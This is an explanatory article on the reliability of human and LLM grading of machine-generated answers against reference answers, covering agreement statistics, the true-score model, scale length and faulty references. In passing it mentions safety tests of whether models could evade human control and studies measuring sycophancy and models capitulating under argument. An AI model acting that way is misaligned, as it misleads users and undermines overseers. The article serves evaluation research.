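# Reliability of Human Grading of Generated Text Against Reference Answers

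## What grading against a reference answer is and what depends on it

Grading against a reference answer is a way to measure the quality of machine-written text. Researchers collect a set of questions and choose a reference answer for each one, which is a text they accept in advance as correct. A system, now usually a large language model (LLM), answers the same questions. People, called raters, then compare each of the system's answers, called outputs, with the reference answer and choose a grade from a short ordered list, such as wrong, partly right and right.

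Researchers use the grades mainly to compare how well different systems answer and to test automatic graders, which are cheaper than human raters, by checking them against the human grades. Any mistakes the raters make affect the results of both.

### One question, three outputs, two raters

Suppose the question is "Why does the Earth have seasons?" and the reference answer is "The Earth's axis leans, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight and longer days for part of the year." Systems A, B and C each answer the question. Two raters separately grade each answer as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right).

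| System | Output | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The axis leans by about 23 degrees, so for part of the year sunlight strikes each hemisphere more directly and for longer each day." | 2 | 2 |
| B | "The axis leans, which brings one hemisphere closer to the Sun and makes it warmer." | 1 | 2 |
| C | "The Earth is closer to the Sun in summer than in winter." | 0 | 0 |

Output B names the right cause, the tilt of the Earth's axis, but gets the mechanism wrong. The tilt changes the angle of the sunlight and the length of the day, and hardly changes the distance to the Sun. Rater 1 caught the error, but Rater 2 gave full marks because both the output and the reference answer mention a tilted axis.

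Real studies use very similar scales. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compares LLM graders with human ones, uses a three-grade measure from the software library RAGAS: 0 for no alignment with the reference, 2 for partial alignment and 4 for exact alignment. An LLM grades each output twice, with the texts in a different order each time, and the final score is the average of the two grades divided by 4.

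Grades like 0, 1 and 2 form an ordinal scale. They have an order, but the step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Averaging the grades treats the steps as equal. A system with fifty 0s and fifty 2s has the same mean as one with a hundred 1s, but whether the two are equally good depends on how much a partly right answer is worth to the person who needs it.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, by Artstein and Poesio, defines observed agreement as the share of items to which two raters give the same grade. Here the raters match on A and C but differ on B, so observed agreement is two thirds. Raters sometimes match by chance, so coefficients such as Cohen's kappa subtract an estimate of chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance.

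Correlation, unlike agreement, measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. If one rater gives four outputs the grades 0, 0, 1, 1 and another gives them 1, 1, 2, 2, the correlation is +1 but the observed agreement is zero, because one rater always grades one point higher than the other. Two outputs are tied when a rater gives them the same grade. Rater 2's grades tie A with B, while Rater 1's contain no tie.

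### What people do with the grades

Researchers compare systems by averaging each system's grades over many questions. On the question about seasons, Rater 1 grades system A higher than system B, while Rater 2 gives them the same grade. One question is not enough to compare the systems. But if Rater 2 habitually gives full marks to any output that shares a key phrase with the reference, system B may gain an advantage on many questions, and a longer test will not remove it.

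The other use of human grades is metric validation, also called meta-evaluation, which means testing a metric by comparing its scores with those grades. A metric is any automatic procedure that scores outputs, from a count of the words an output shares with the reference to an LLM judge, a language model that researchers prompt to give grades. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) describe human judgement as the de facto standard in the field and correlation with it as the usual test. They also found that problems in the human grades put the published correlations in doubt. They point out that the first validation of the RAGAS metrics used two annotators.

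Suppose a metric scores A at 0.7, B at 0.8 and C at 0.1. Judged against Rater 1's grades, it puts A and B in the wrong order, but Rater 2's grades do not rank either above the other, so the metric cannot get their order wrong. One careless grade has changed the evaluation of the metric.

### "Agrees with humans"

LLM judges now do much of the grading in AI evaluation, including safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that people are too slow and expensive for the growing volume of tests. Some of those tests check whether a model could help with a cyberattack or evade human control. Papers that use a judge usually report that it agrees with humans, but this is a comparison of two sets of grades, and either set may be wrong.

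One example comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes, right or wrong. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an LLM judge marked answers using a correct and an incorrect answer from the dataset. Two human raters agreed with each other 95.7% of the time. The judge agreed with the first rater on 90.2% of items and with the second on 86.0%. Its agreement with humans therefore differs by about four points depending on which rater is the standard, and neither percentage shows who was right when the judge and rater disagreed.

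The dependence can be worse when the scale has a middle grade. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether models abandon a position under philosophical argument. The judge compared each response under pressure with the model's own earlier response, not with a reference answer, and graded it 0 (held its position), 1 (gave way partly) or 2 (gave way fully). Two people graded the same 30 items and gave the same grade on 20 of them. Nine of the ten disagreements were over whether the model had given way at all. Such disagreements directly affect the headline figure, which counts every grade of 1 or 2 as a capitulation. Capitulation rates ranged from 23.3% to 86.7% across the models, and a gap that large could remain even with considerable grading error. The 7.8-point gap between Qwen 3 32B (68.9%) and Llama 3.3 70B (61.1%) is much less secure.

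More raters help, up to a point. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, had three people label about 1,000 responses and took the majority label as the human verdict. All three agreed on 88.3% of the responses. Agreement was lowest on the prompts the benchmark calls Covert, both among the humans and between the humans and the LLM judges. The judges may be less reliable on those prompts, or the majority label may be, since either would lower the agreement between them.

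Expert raters are the usual remedy, and probably the right one for specialised subjects. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up an LLM judge on expert-graded benchmarks, including two in biology and one on safety. It measured each method by its distance from the expert grades. The best method, a single scoring guide in the prompt, reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points against the study's baselines. The study treated the expert grades as correct, so if the experts had been too lenient on some topic, a method that copied their leniency would have counted as more accurate.

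### Two raters can agree and both be wrong

Rater 1 correctly gave output B a 1. If Rater 1 had read as hastily as Rater 2 and also given it a 2, observed agreement would have risen from two thirds to 100%, even though the grades would have been less accurate.

Reliability is, loosely, the consistency of the grades, or whether another rater, or the same rater a week later, would give the same ones. Validity is whether the grades capture what the researcher set out to measure, here whether the answer is correct. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity, since raters who contradict each other cannot all be right. They add that two observers of an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Artstein (2017) likewise writes in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that a reliable process is necessary but not sufficient for correct labels.

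In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators compared 400 short answers with reference answers without seeing the LLM judge's labels. The annotators' kappa was 0.95, and the judge's kappa was 0.97 with one and 0.93 with the other. On one dataset, HotpotQA, the annotators' kappa fell to 0.85, while the judge's kappa with the first annotator stayed at 0.97. The paper attributes the disagreement to ambiguous reference answers rather than to errors by the judge. That may well be right, but the judge and the first annotator would also agree at 0.97 if they misread ambiguous references in the same way. Only re-examining the disputed items could show which explanation is correct.

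LLM judges can also share habits with each other. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people score analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the people. Each LLM judge correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the average human score. The paper concludes that the LLM judges follow a pattern common to models instead of human judgement. The common pattern seems well supported, but the departure from human judgement is less certain, because the people barely shared a judgement to follow, and noise in their average score would lower even an excellent judge's correlation with it.

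Matching a fixed set of labels is also weak evidence that a grader has recognised the quality the labels stand for. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that graders blind to the quality under test still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, though guessing accounts for some of those matches.

### The true-score model

Psychologists and educational testers have a standard way of making reliability exact, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, carried it over to text generation. Each observed grade G is the sum of a true grade T and a rater error E:

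G = T + E

The true grade is a property of the output. The error varies from one grading to the next and averages out to zero. If the error is unrelated to the true grade, the variances add up (variance being the average squared distance from the mean), and reliability is the share of the total that comes from true differences between outputs:

reliability = variance of T / variance of G = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

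With a true variance of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.2, reliability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Reliability ranges from 0, where the grades contain only rater error, to 1, where they contain none. A value of 0.5 means that true differences and error contribute equally (Matheson, 2019, *We need to talk about reliability*).

Nobody can observe T, so the ratio has to be estimated indirectly. If two raters grade the same outputs, their grades are G₁ = T + E₁ and G₂ = T + E₂. If their errors are unrelated to each other, the two sets of grades share only T, so their covariance (how much they vary together) equals the variance of T. If the raters are also equally noisy, both sets have the same variance, and the product of their standard deviations is the variance of G. Correlation is covariance divided by that product, so the correlation between the two raters is the variance of T divided by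 the variance of G, which is the reliability.

The ratio depends on both the rater and the set of outputs. If the rater from the example above, with the same error variance of 0.2, grades outputs whose true variance is only 0.1, reliability drops from 0.75 to 0.33. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) showed a similar effect in simulation with a related coefficient, which measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank the answers. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing the spread of quality among the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

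The term "true grade" can be misleading, because T in this model is the average that a grade would approach over endless repeated gradings. The textbook chapter *Reliability* distinguishes this average from the actual truth, which does not depend on measurement. If every available rater reads as hastily as Rater 2, the average grade for output B approaches 2, so its true grade in the model is 2 even though the correct grade is 1.

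An error that both raters share raises the estimate of reliability. Suppose the correct grades have a variance of 0.6, the shared error adds 0.1, and each rater's own errors add 0.1, all uncorrelated. The two raters' grades will then correlate at 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, although the correct grades account for only 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 of the variance in each rater's grades.

There are good reasons to expect that rater error is often not purely random. On a short scale, error can only lower the grade of an output that deserves the top one. Graders also make some mistakes more often than others. When Zhu had the LLM Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers for required points, it marked 10.4% of the missing points as present but only 0.1% of the present points as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors. Human coders also disagree in patterned ways. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability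 Measurement without Limits* showed that a program trained on their labels can tolerate a lot of random noise, but learns a systematic habit as readily as the real pattern, which makes its measured performance look better than it is.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) estimates these habits directly, using a statistical model that predicts each score from the type of grader, human or LLM, and from features of the output such as its length. Such a model can show whether an LLM judge favours long outputs more than people do. Whether the LLM or the human graders weigh length appropriately is a question of validity, and answering it requires evidence beyond the two sets of scores.

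Three common conditions make rater error harder to detect or more damaging. When a scale has few grades, many outputs tie and raters often match by luck. Two people choosing at random would agree on half the items with two grades and on a third with three. When most items get the same grade, which is called skew, agreement can be high even though the raters cannot tell good outputs from bad. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items fall in one of two categories, and chance alone produces 90.5% agreement. When the outputs are nearly identical, the true variance shrinks but the rater error does not. The rater is then like Matheson's bathroom scale, which can distinguish a brick from a feather but is no use for comparing one factory brick with the next.

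## How a rater turns a comparison with a reference into a grade

Rater error builds up over several decisions that a rater makes between reading the question and choosing a grade, and two careful raters can differ at any of them. The true-score model represents this error as a single number.

### One output, step by step

Suppose the question is "Why does ice float on water?" and the reference answer is "Water expands when it freezes because its molecules settle into an open lattice, so ice is less dense than liquid water." A system outputs: "Ice floats because it is less dense than water. When water freezes, its molecules lock into a rigid structure with air trapped between them, which takes up about 9% more space. This is also why pipes burst in winter." Two careful raters, Ruth and Omar, grade it on the earlier scale from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right).

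Ruth and Omar begin by interpreting the question. Ruth thinks it asks what makes ice float, so for her "it is less dense" is a full answer. Omar thinks that anyone who asks wants to know why ice is less dense, since most solids sink in their own liquid. How a rater reads the question affects the rest of the grading. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an output, "secondary school", and a reference, "secondary school teachers", which are equivalent only because the question asked which types of teachers were retiring.

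Next they look for the claims in the reference. Omar finds three: ice is less dense than water, water expands when it freezes, and the open lattice causes the expansion. Ruth counts the first two as one, because a fixed amount of water that takes up more room is less dense by definition. If they grade by the share of claims matched, an output that leaves out only the lattice claim gets half marks from Ruth and two thirds from Omar.

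Then they match the claims with the output. "Takes up about 9% more space" clearly matches "expands", though they share no words. "Rigid structure" is harder to match. Ruth accepts it as a plain way to describe a lattice. Omar rejects it because nearly all solids are rigid, and the openness of the lattice explains why ice floats.

Raters often disagree about how closely an answer must match the reference. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three graduate students and three LLM judges mark answers true or false against references. One question asked for Neil Armstrong's exact words on the Moon. The reference had "one small step for a man", and the output left out the "a". The students accepted the output, but the LLM judges rejected it. Badshah and Sajjad side with the LLM judges, which is reasonable for a question about exact words. But the "a" is hard to hear on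 the recording, so the students' grade is defensible too.

Ruth and Omar now note what is missing, contradicted or added. The trapped air is a mistake, since the gaps in the lattice are empty, but the reference doesn't mention air. Omar decides that the output contradicts the word "open", while Ruth counts the air as an addition and reads it as a loose description of empty space. The 9% and the burst pipes are also additions. Both are true, but the raters can't learn that from the reference.

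In *No Free Labels*, a study of LLM judges, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025, revised April 2026) told their human graders to accept extra information unless it was obviously wrong based on the reference. Graders therefore don't have to check every added fact, but the rule also lets through false additions on points the reference doesn't cover.

The rater then weighs the faults. The same guidelines treated errors more strictly than omissions. Graders had to reject a response with the right final answer if its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference. If something was missing, they judged whether it was crucial, and when unsure they leaned towards "Correct" or chose "Unsure". Under those rules Omar would reject the ice output, but Ruth sees its fault as a slip in a supporting detail.

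Finally, the raters choose a grade. Even if they agreed about every fault, their grades could differ because "partly right" can describe a wide range of answers. Ruth gives a 2 because she keeps the top grade for answers a reader could rely on, while Omar gives a 1 because he keeps it for answers with no errors.

The two grades don't show which of these decisions caused the difference. Raters can also disagree about an answer's faults and still give it the same grade. If Ruth had given a 1 because the lattice was missing, and Omar had given a 1 because of the air, observed agreement would be perfect.

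Such disagreement is common even among specialists. Krumdick and colleagues used questions written to have unambiguous answers and gave the graders references that experts had checked. Three graders marked each of 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or not sure. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses.

### Four kinds of scale

The simplest scale anchored to a reference has two grades. Bulian and colleagues showed raters a question, a Wikipedia passage, the reference and an output, and asked up to four yes/no questions. The first was "Is the second answer a completely different answer?" If not, raters decided whether the output would "convey at least the same information to someone asking this question", without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Raters who said no then said whether the output removed important information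 and whether it added misleading or excessive information. These last two answers record why an output failed.

An early version of the question asked only whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, and raters were often confused about the details until the question included the full definition. With the final wording, all raters agreed on over 88% of the examples that had more than one rating, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84. However, the answers were mostly short phrases, so raters had few claims to find and weigh. The test is deliberately one-sided, so an output that improves on the reference passes, while one that loses important information fails.

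A three-grade scale adds partial credit. The RAGAS measure described earlier has grades for no, partial and exact alignment with the reference. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave LLM judges similar anchors for how much of a user's request a plan covers, with 1 for "full coverage", 0.5 for "partial" and 0 for "major intent missed". Neither set of anchors defines how large an omission has to be to lower the grade from full to partial, which is where Ruth and Omar disagree.

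The 0 to 5 scale comes from the Semantic Textual Similarity competitions, which began in 2012. Raters compare two sentences and give a 5 if they mean the same thing, a 4 if only unimportant details differ, a 3 if important information differs or is missing, a 2 if they share some details, a 1 if they share only a topic, and a 0 if they don't share even that. Neither sentence is treated as the correct answer, so the scale measures similarity, not correctness. If the reference is "Ice is less dense than liquid water", the output "Ice is denser than liquid water" is false but could earn a middling grade because it is close in topic and detail. An output that adds a correct and useful fact can lose a point.

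Machine translation researchers have often used a 0 to 100 scale in a method called direct assessment. The rater reads a reference translation and an output, then moves a slider to show how well the output expresses the meaning of the reference. The scale has few or no verbal labels between its ends, so one rater's 70 may be another's 85. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the rater's average from each score and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This removes a rater's general leniency, but not the effect of how that rater interprets a particular word.

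Ruth's and Omar's grades for the ice output might look like this on the four scales:

| Scale | What the rater decides | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no equivalence | Could the output replace the reference without loss or misleading additions? | Yes | No |
| Three grades | Is the output wrong, partly right or right? | 2 | 1 |
| 0 to 5 similarity | Are the differences in meaning important? | 4 | 3 |
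| 0 to 100 assessment | How well does the output express the meaning of the reference? | 85 | 60 |

The disagreement is the same in every row, but it looks total on the first scale and moderate on the last. A later section covers how many grades a scale should have.

Instructions can also specify the distance between grades. Dev and colleagues had non-experts grade essays on a scale from 1 to 6 and told them that the step from 3 to 4 was as large as the step from 5 to 6. This makes averaging the grades easier to justify, provided that the graders could follow the instruction, but the study did not test whether they did.

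### Disagreement about partial credit

*AgentJudgeBench* shows how often disagreements between graders involve the middle grade. In each of its 3,808 tasks, a model has to plan a series of calls to software tools, and the reference is the expected series. Six LLM judges graded plans from five models as 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects: choice of tools, names of the inputs, order of the calls and coverage of the request.

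Verma and colleagues published the full breakdown for the pair of judges that agreed most and the pair that agreed least. At least one judge gave a 0.5 in 94.7% of the first pair's disagreements and 96.8% of the second pair's.

The high share of disagreements involving a 0.5 comes mostly from how often the judges used each grade. They rarely gave a 0, so disagreements between 0 and 1 were bound to be rare. If each judge had used the three grades at the same rates but without looking at the plans, about 86% of the first pair's disagreements and 91% of the second's would still have involved a 0.5. The actual percentages are somewhat higher, which fits the idea that graders mostly disagree about degree.

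The second pair's disagreements also go mostly in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a 1 where GPT-OSS-20B gave a 0.5 in 18.2% of all verdicts, and the reverse happened in 8.3%. GPT-OSS-20B seems to apply a stricter threshold for full marks, much as Omar does. These figures are for LLM judges, so they don't show whether people's disagreements involve the middle grade as often.

### When the reference is at fault

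So far the reference has been correct and complete. Often it is neither, or it is just one of many good answers.

When a reference is incomplete, raters can penalise an output for correct information that the reference omits. Bulian and colleagues describe a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans. The reference was "HIV/AIDS", and an output added the use of immunosuppressive medication. Their raters accepted the output because the instructions allowed answers that improved on the reference and the raters had the source passage. A rater who had only the reference and was told to look for a match could easily have marked the extra cause as an error.

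When a task has many good answers, a reference can make an arbitrary choice look required. In one task in *AgentJudgeBench*, a user asked whether a payment was unusual. The expected plan checked the time of the payment, then the amount, and then combined the results. A model's plan checked the amount first, but the order of these two checks doesn't matter. A rule-based program that compared the plans position by position gave the model's plan 0.33 for order, while an LLM judge gave it 1.

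Verma and colleagues had people check that program's scores on 120 hard plans, with one person per plan. The people agreed with 92.7% of the 480 scores, but with only 82.5% of those for the names of the inputs. In about 16 of the 21 disagreements on that aspect, the plan included extra inputs that the tools allowed but the reference did not use. Among the LLM judges, QwQ-32B matched the program best on these plans, at 82.9%, but it matched the human verdicts only 74.3% of the time, behind GPT-OSS-120B at 79.4%. Since only one person checked each plan, some of that change may reflect individual taste.

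When a reference is wrong, the rater can either follow it or overrule it. Krumdick and colleagues told their graders to note any error but to grade "as if the reference is correct". This keeps the grades consistent, because raters don't each correct the reference in their own way. But every rater then repeats the reference's mistake, so agreement is high even though the grades are wrong.

Mistakes in references can be frequent. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 were either incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

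They corrected those references and added 160 finance questions, for which financial professionals wrote the references. Six models answered all 200 questions, which produced the 1,200 responses that people graded. Five of the models then acted as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written one. In one of the tests, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o's choices and the human verdicts:

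| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o graded answers poorly when it could not answer the question itself and had no good reference, and it did even worse when its own wrong answer served as the reference. Giving it a human-written reference fixed most of the problem.

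A further test suggests that whether a reference is correct matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa with the human graders was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. With plausible references that people had edited to make them wrong, it fell to 0.21, lower than with no reference.

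The direct evidence here is about LLM judges. A person who can't answer the question probably depends on the reference much as an LLM judge does, but the human graders always had a checked reference, and nobody tested how they would have graded without one or with a wrong one. The human-written references also had an advantage, because the human graders had used them to produce the verdicts that served as the standard. The comparison left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no consensus or settled on "not sure", so the figures describe the clearer cases.

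*AgentJudgeBench* also tested grading without the reference, and the judges agreed more often. On average, pairs of judges gave the same grade 79.1% of the time with the reference and 92.6% without it, and mean kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.56. Verma and colleagues do not regard this as real consensus. They attribute it to an instruction in the prompt to give a 1 unless the judge saw a clear fault. But the prompt that included the reference had a similar instruction, so this can't be the whole explanation. Judges probably also noticed fewer faults when they had no expected plan for comparison.

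The extra agreement did not make the judges more accurate on hard requests. The best judge matched the rule-based program 83.4% of the time with the reference and 79.7% without it. Part of that gap is expected, because the program also scores plans against the reference. But across all levels of difficulty, two judges did better without the reference, GPT-5.4 by 1.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9.

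Verma and colleagues think that these two judges relied on the reference too heavily. To test this, they gave Gemini the reference from a different task, and Gemini's agreement with the program stayed the same or rose by up to 1.8 points. They take this as confirmation, but it is odd evidence for heavy reliance, because a judge that compared each plan with an unrelated one should have marked nearly everything wrong. Gemini may have graded differently just because the prompt contained a reference, regardless of its content.

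### One scoring guide or a list of criteria

Researchers can make some of these decisions for the rater by writing a list of criteria in advance. For the ice question, the list might give one point for lower density and one for the open lattice. Ruth and Omar would no longer have to agree on how many claims the reference contains or how much each one is worth.

Dev and colleagues compared the two methods for LLM graders. In the single-guide method, the model read one scoring guide and gave a grade. In the list method, it answered yes or no to each criterion separately, and the grade was the sum of the points. The errors below are the average difference between the model's grade and the expert grade, as a share of the scale.

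On 48 biology answers with 1 to 22 criteria each, the single guide did slightly better with the larger models, and the list did better with the smaller ones. GPT-4.1's error was 0.120 with the guide and 0.144 with the list. The list's advantage was clearest with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error was 0.263 with the guide and 0.155 with the list. Most of these differences are well within the margin of error. On 70 records of models trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, the single guide had the lower error with all five models.

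Another method split a general guide into weighted sub-criteria. It had higher errors than the single guide with every model, on both essays and responses to harmful requests. For GPT-4o, the error on responses to harmful requests was 0.105 with the single guide and 0.196 with the sub-criteria.

The reduction of 9 to 25 points mentioned earlier comes from a separate comparison with older or smaller models that also used a single guide, so it shows the benefit of a better model, not of a simpler format. The evidence for the single guide comes from the smaller and less consistent differences above.

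None of this shows which format suits human raters. The study's six non-experts never graded the same answers in both formats. Three graded essays with an overall scoring guide, and three graded the biology answers point by point, with no partial points. The average error was 0.159 for the essay group and 0.187 for the biology group, but the tasks were too different for a comparison. Both tasks also used scoring guides rather than reference answers in the sense used here.

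People may well respond to a list of criteria differently from a model that judges each criterion in a separate call, because they can keep the whole answer in mind while checking each point. A list would probably reduce Ruth and Omar's disagreement about how to weigh the ice output, but it would not settle whether "rigid structure" earns the point for the open lattice.

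## How many grades a scale should have

If Ruth and Omar could only grade the ice answer as wrong or not wrong, they would agree. With eleven grades, they might give it an 8 and a 6, and they would probably also disagree about many answers that both now call partly right. With that many grades, a rater has to choose between a 6 and a 7 even when nothing in the answer or the instructions settles it, and might choose differently the next day. But with few grades, an answer with one slip and an answer with three serious gaps can both be graded "partly right".

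### Merging grades raises agreement

Suppose Ruth and Omar grade ten outputs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Omar | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If two raters give the same grade to five of ten outputs, observed agreement is 50%. If a researcher then merges grades 4 and 5 into "good" and the rest into "poor", and the raters now match on nine of the ten, agreement rises to 90%, even though neither rater has read anything more carefully. Merging can turn a disagreement into a match but can't separate two equal grades, so it never lowers observed agreement.

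Correcting for chance helps only partly. Cohen's kappa rises from 0.37 to 0.80 with this cut, but it stays at about 0.37 if the researcher separates the 5s from the other grades. Someone who tries every cut and reports the best one will make the raters seem to agree more than they do.

*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) tested the possible ways to merge six levels of truthfulness into three or two, using crowd workers' judgements of statements about COVID-19. Even the best groupings left agreement among the workers about the same and slightly reduced their agreement with experts.

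Counting grades within one point of each other as agreement is also lenient. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people graded 300 machine-written continuations from 1 to 5, and 82.7% of their grades were within a point of each other. But their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.324. Their grades differed by 0.82 points on average. Judging from the kappa, two people who gave each grade as often as they did, but without reading the texts, would have differed by about 1.2 points.

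### How much information a coarse scale loses

The loss can be calculated if output quality follows a normal distribution. Suppose quality X has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a rater who makes no errors gives a 1 to every output above a cut c and a 0 to the rest. If a share p of the outputs is above the cut, the standard deviation of the grades is √(p(1 − p)).

Because X has a mean of 0, the covariance of grade and quality is the average of X times the grade. Outputs below the cut contribute nothing, so the average is the integral of xφ(x) from c upwards, where φ is the height of the normal curve. That integral is φ(c). The standard deviation of X is 1, so dividing by the standard deviation of the grades gives the correlation:

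correlation = φ(c) / √(p(1 − p))

If a two-grade scale cuts normally distributed quality at the median, the correlation between grades and quality is 0.80, which is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut (0.399) divided by the standard deviation of the grades (0.5). If the cut puts 90% of the outputs on one side, it lies 1.28 standard deviations from the mean. The curve's height there is 0.1755 and the standard deviation of the grades is 0.3, so the correlation drops to 0.585. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in quality that the grades capture, which is 64% for the median cut and 34% for the 90/10 cut.

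The formula extends to more grades. A grade of 0, 1 or 2 is the number of cuts, out of two, that the output passed, so the covariance is the sum of the curve's heights at both cuts. For three equally common grades, the cuts are at −0.43 and 0.43, the heights add up to 0.727, and the standard deviation of the grades is 0.816, so the correlation is 0.727/0.816 = 0.89. For five equally common grades, the four heights add up to 1.333, the standard deviation is 1.414, and the correlation is 0.94.

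| Grades | Share of outputs in each | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% and 10% | 0.585 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.97 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few grades, and only if raters use them. If a scale has three grades and 90% of outputs get the top grade, with 5% in each of the other two, the correlation is 0.58, no better than with two grades split 90 to 10.

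Real raters also make errors before they choose a grade. If those errors are normally distributed too, the correlation between grade and true quality is the figure in the table times the square root of the reliability of the rater's impression. With a reliability of 0.50, five grades give a correlation of 0.67 and ten give 0.68. That gain disappears if the longer scale lowers the rater's reliability to about 0.47. Going from two equal grades to three raises the correlation from 0.56 to 0.63, and reliability would have to fall to 0.40 to cancel that gain. On these assumptions, it is usually worth adding a third grade but rarely worth adding a tenth.

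### Experiments on the number of grades

The best-known experiment is in Preston and Colman's *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000). They had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant on five aspects of service, using scales with every number of grades from 2 to 11 and another with 101. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The table shows how well the two sets of ratings correlated.

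| Grades | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.90 |

The scales with two and three grades did significantly worse than those with six to ten, and the 101-grade scale did significantly worse than those with eight and nine. The five-grade scale did not differ significantly from any other. Scores on the longer scales also tended to correlate better with an overall rating of the shop or restaurant, but none of those differences were significant.

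Some of the disadvantage of short scales is arithmetical. If two sets of impressions correlate at 0.80 and a researcher cuts both at the median, the grades match on about 80% of items but correlate at only 0.59. Shortening a scale therefore tends to raise exact agreement and lower correlation.

Preston and Colman measured whether people gave the same ratings again, which doesn't show whether two people would agree, since one rater can be consistently too generous. Bendig's 1954 study, which they review, is closer to the problem here. It found that agreement between raters was about the same with three, five, seven and nine grades, and lower with eleven. In a 1985 simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, agreement improved up to seven grades and hardly at all after that, even with 100. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability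 and Validity of Rating Scales*, recommended four to seven, and warned that offering more grades than people can tell apart is likely to add error.

When the task is hard, the number of grades may barely matter. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, had crowd workers judge the truthfulness of 180 statements by politicians. Ten workers judged each statement on each of three scales, with 3, 6 and 101 levels, and no worker used more than one scale. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.066 and 0.131 on all three scales, so the workers agreed little more than chance would predict.

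The workers did not make full use of the 101-level scale. About 35% of their scores were multiples of ten, and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100. Also, 22% of the workers failed the quality checks on this scale, compared with 12% on the three-level scale.

### Labelled grades and continuous scales

Studies of generated text have more often compared a short list of grades with a continuous scale. *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) compared seven labelled grades with an unmarked line on which raters moved a pointer. Twenty-two university staff rated weather forecasts on each scale, and eight students rated descriptions of images. Different people used each scale.

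Neither format consistently produced better agreement between raters. On Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly raters rank the texts, the line scored higher for the fluency of the image descriptions (0.68 against 0.64) and lower for the readability of the forecasts (0.48 against 0.53). In the main experiments, the systems' average scores on the two formats correlated at 0.94 or more. The line yielded a larger number of significant differences between systems in three comparisons out of four, but the largest advantage was 26 to 23, out of a possible 55. Belz and Kow recommend the line, partly because their raters strongly preferred it, but their results do not seem to show that either format is more reliable.

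*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) reports a much clearer advantage for continuous scores. Three crowd workers rated each of 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences. One method used six grades. Another, magnitude estimation, gave the workers a sentence with a fixed score and had them score the output in proportion, so an output twice as good got twice the score. The paper's own method, RankME, also had workers rank the outputs against each other.

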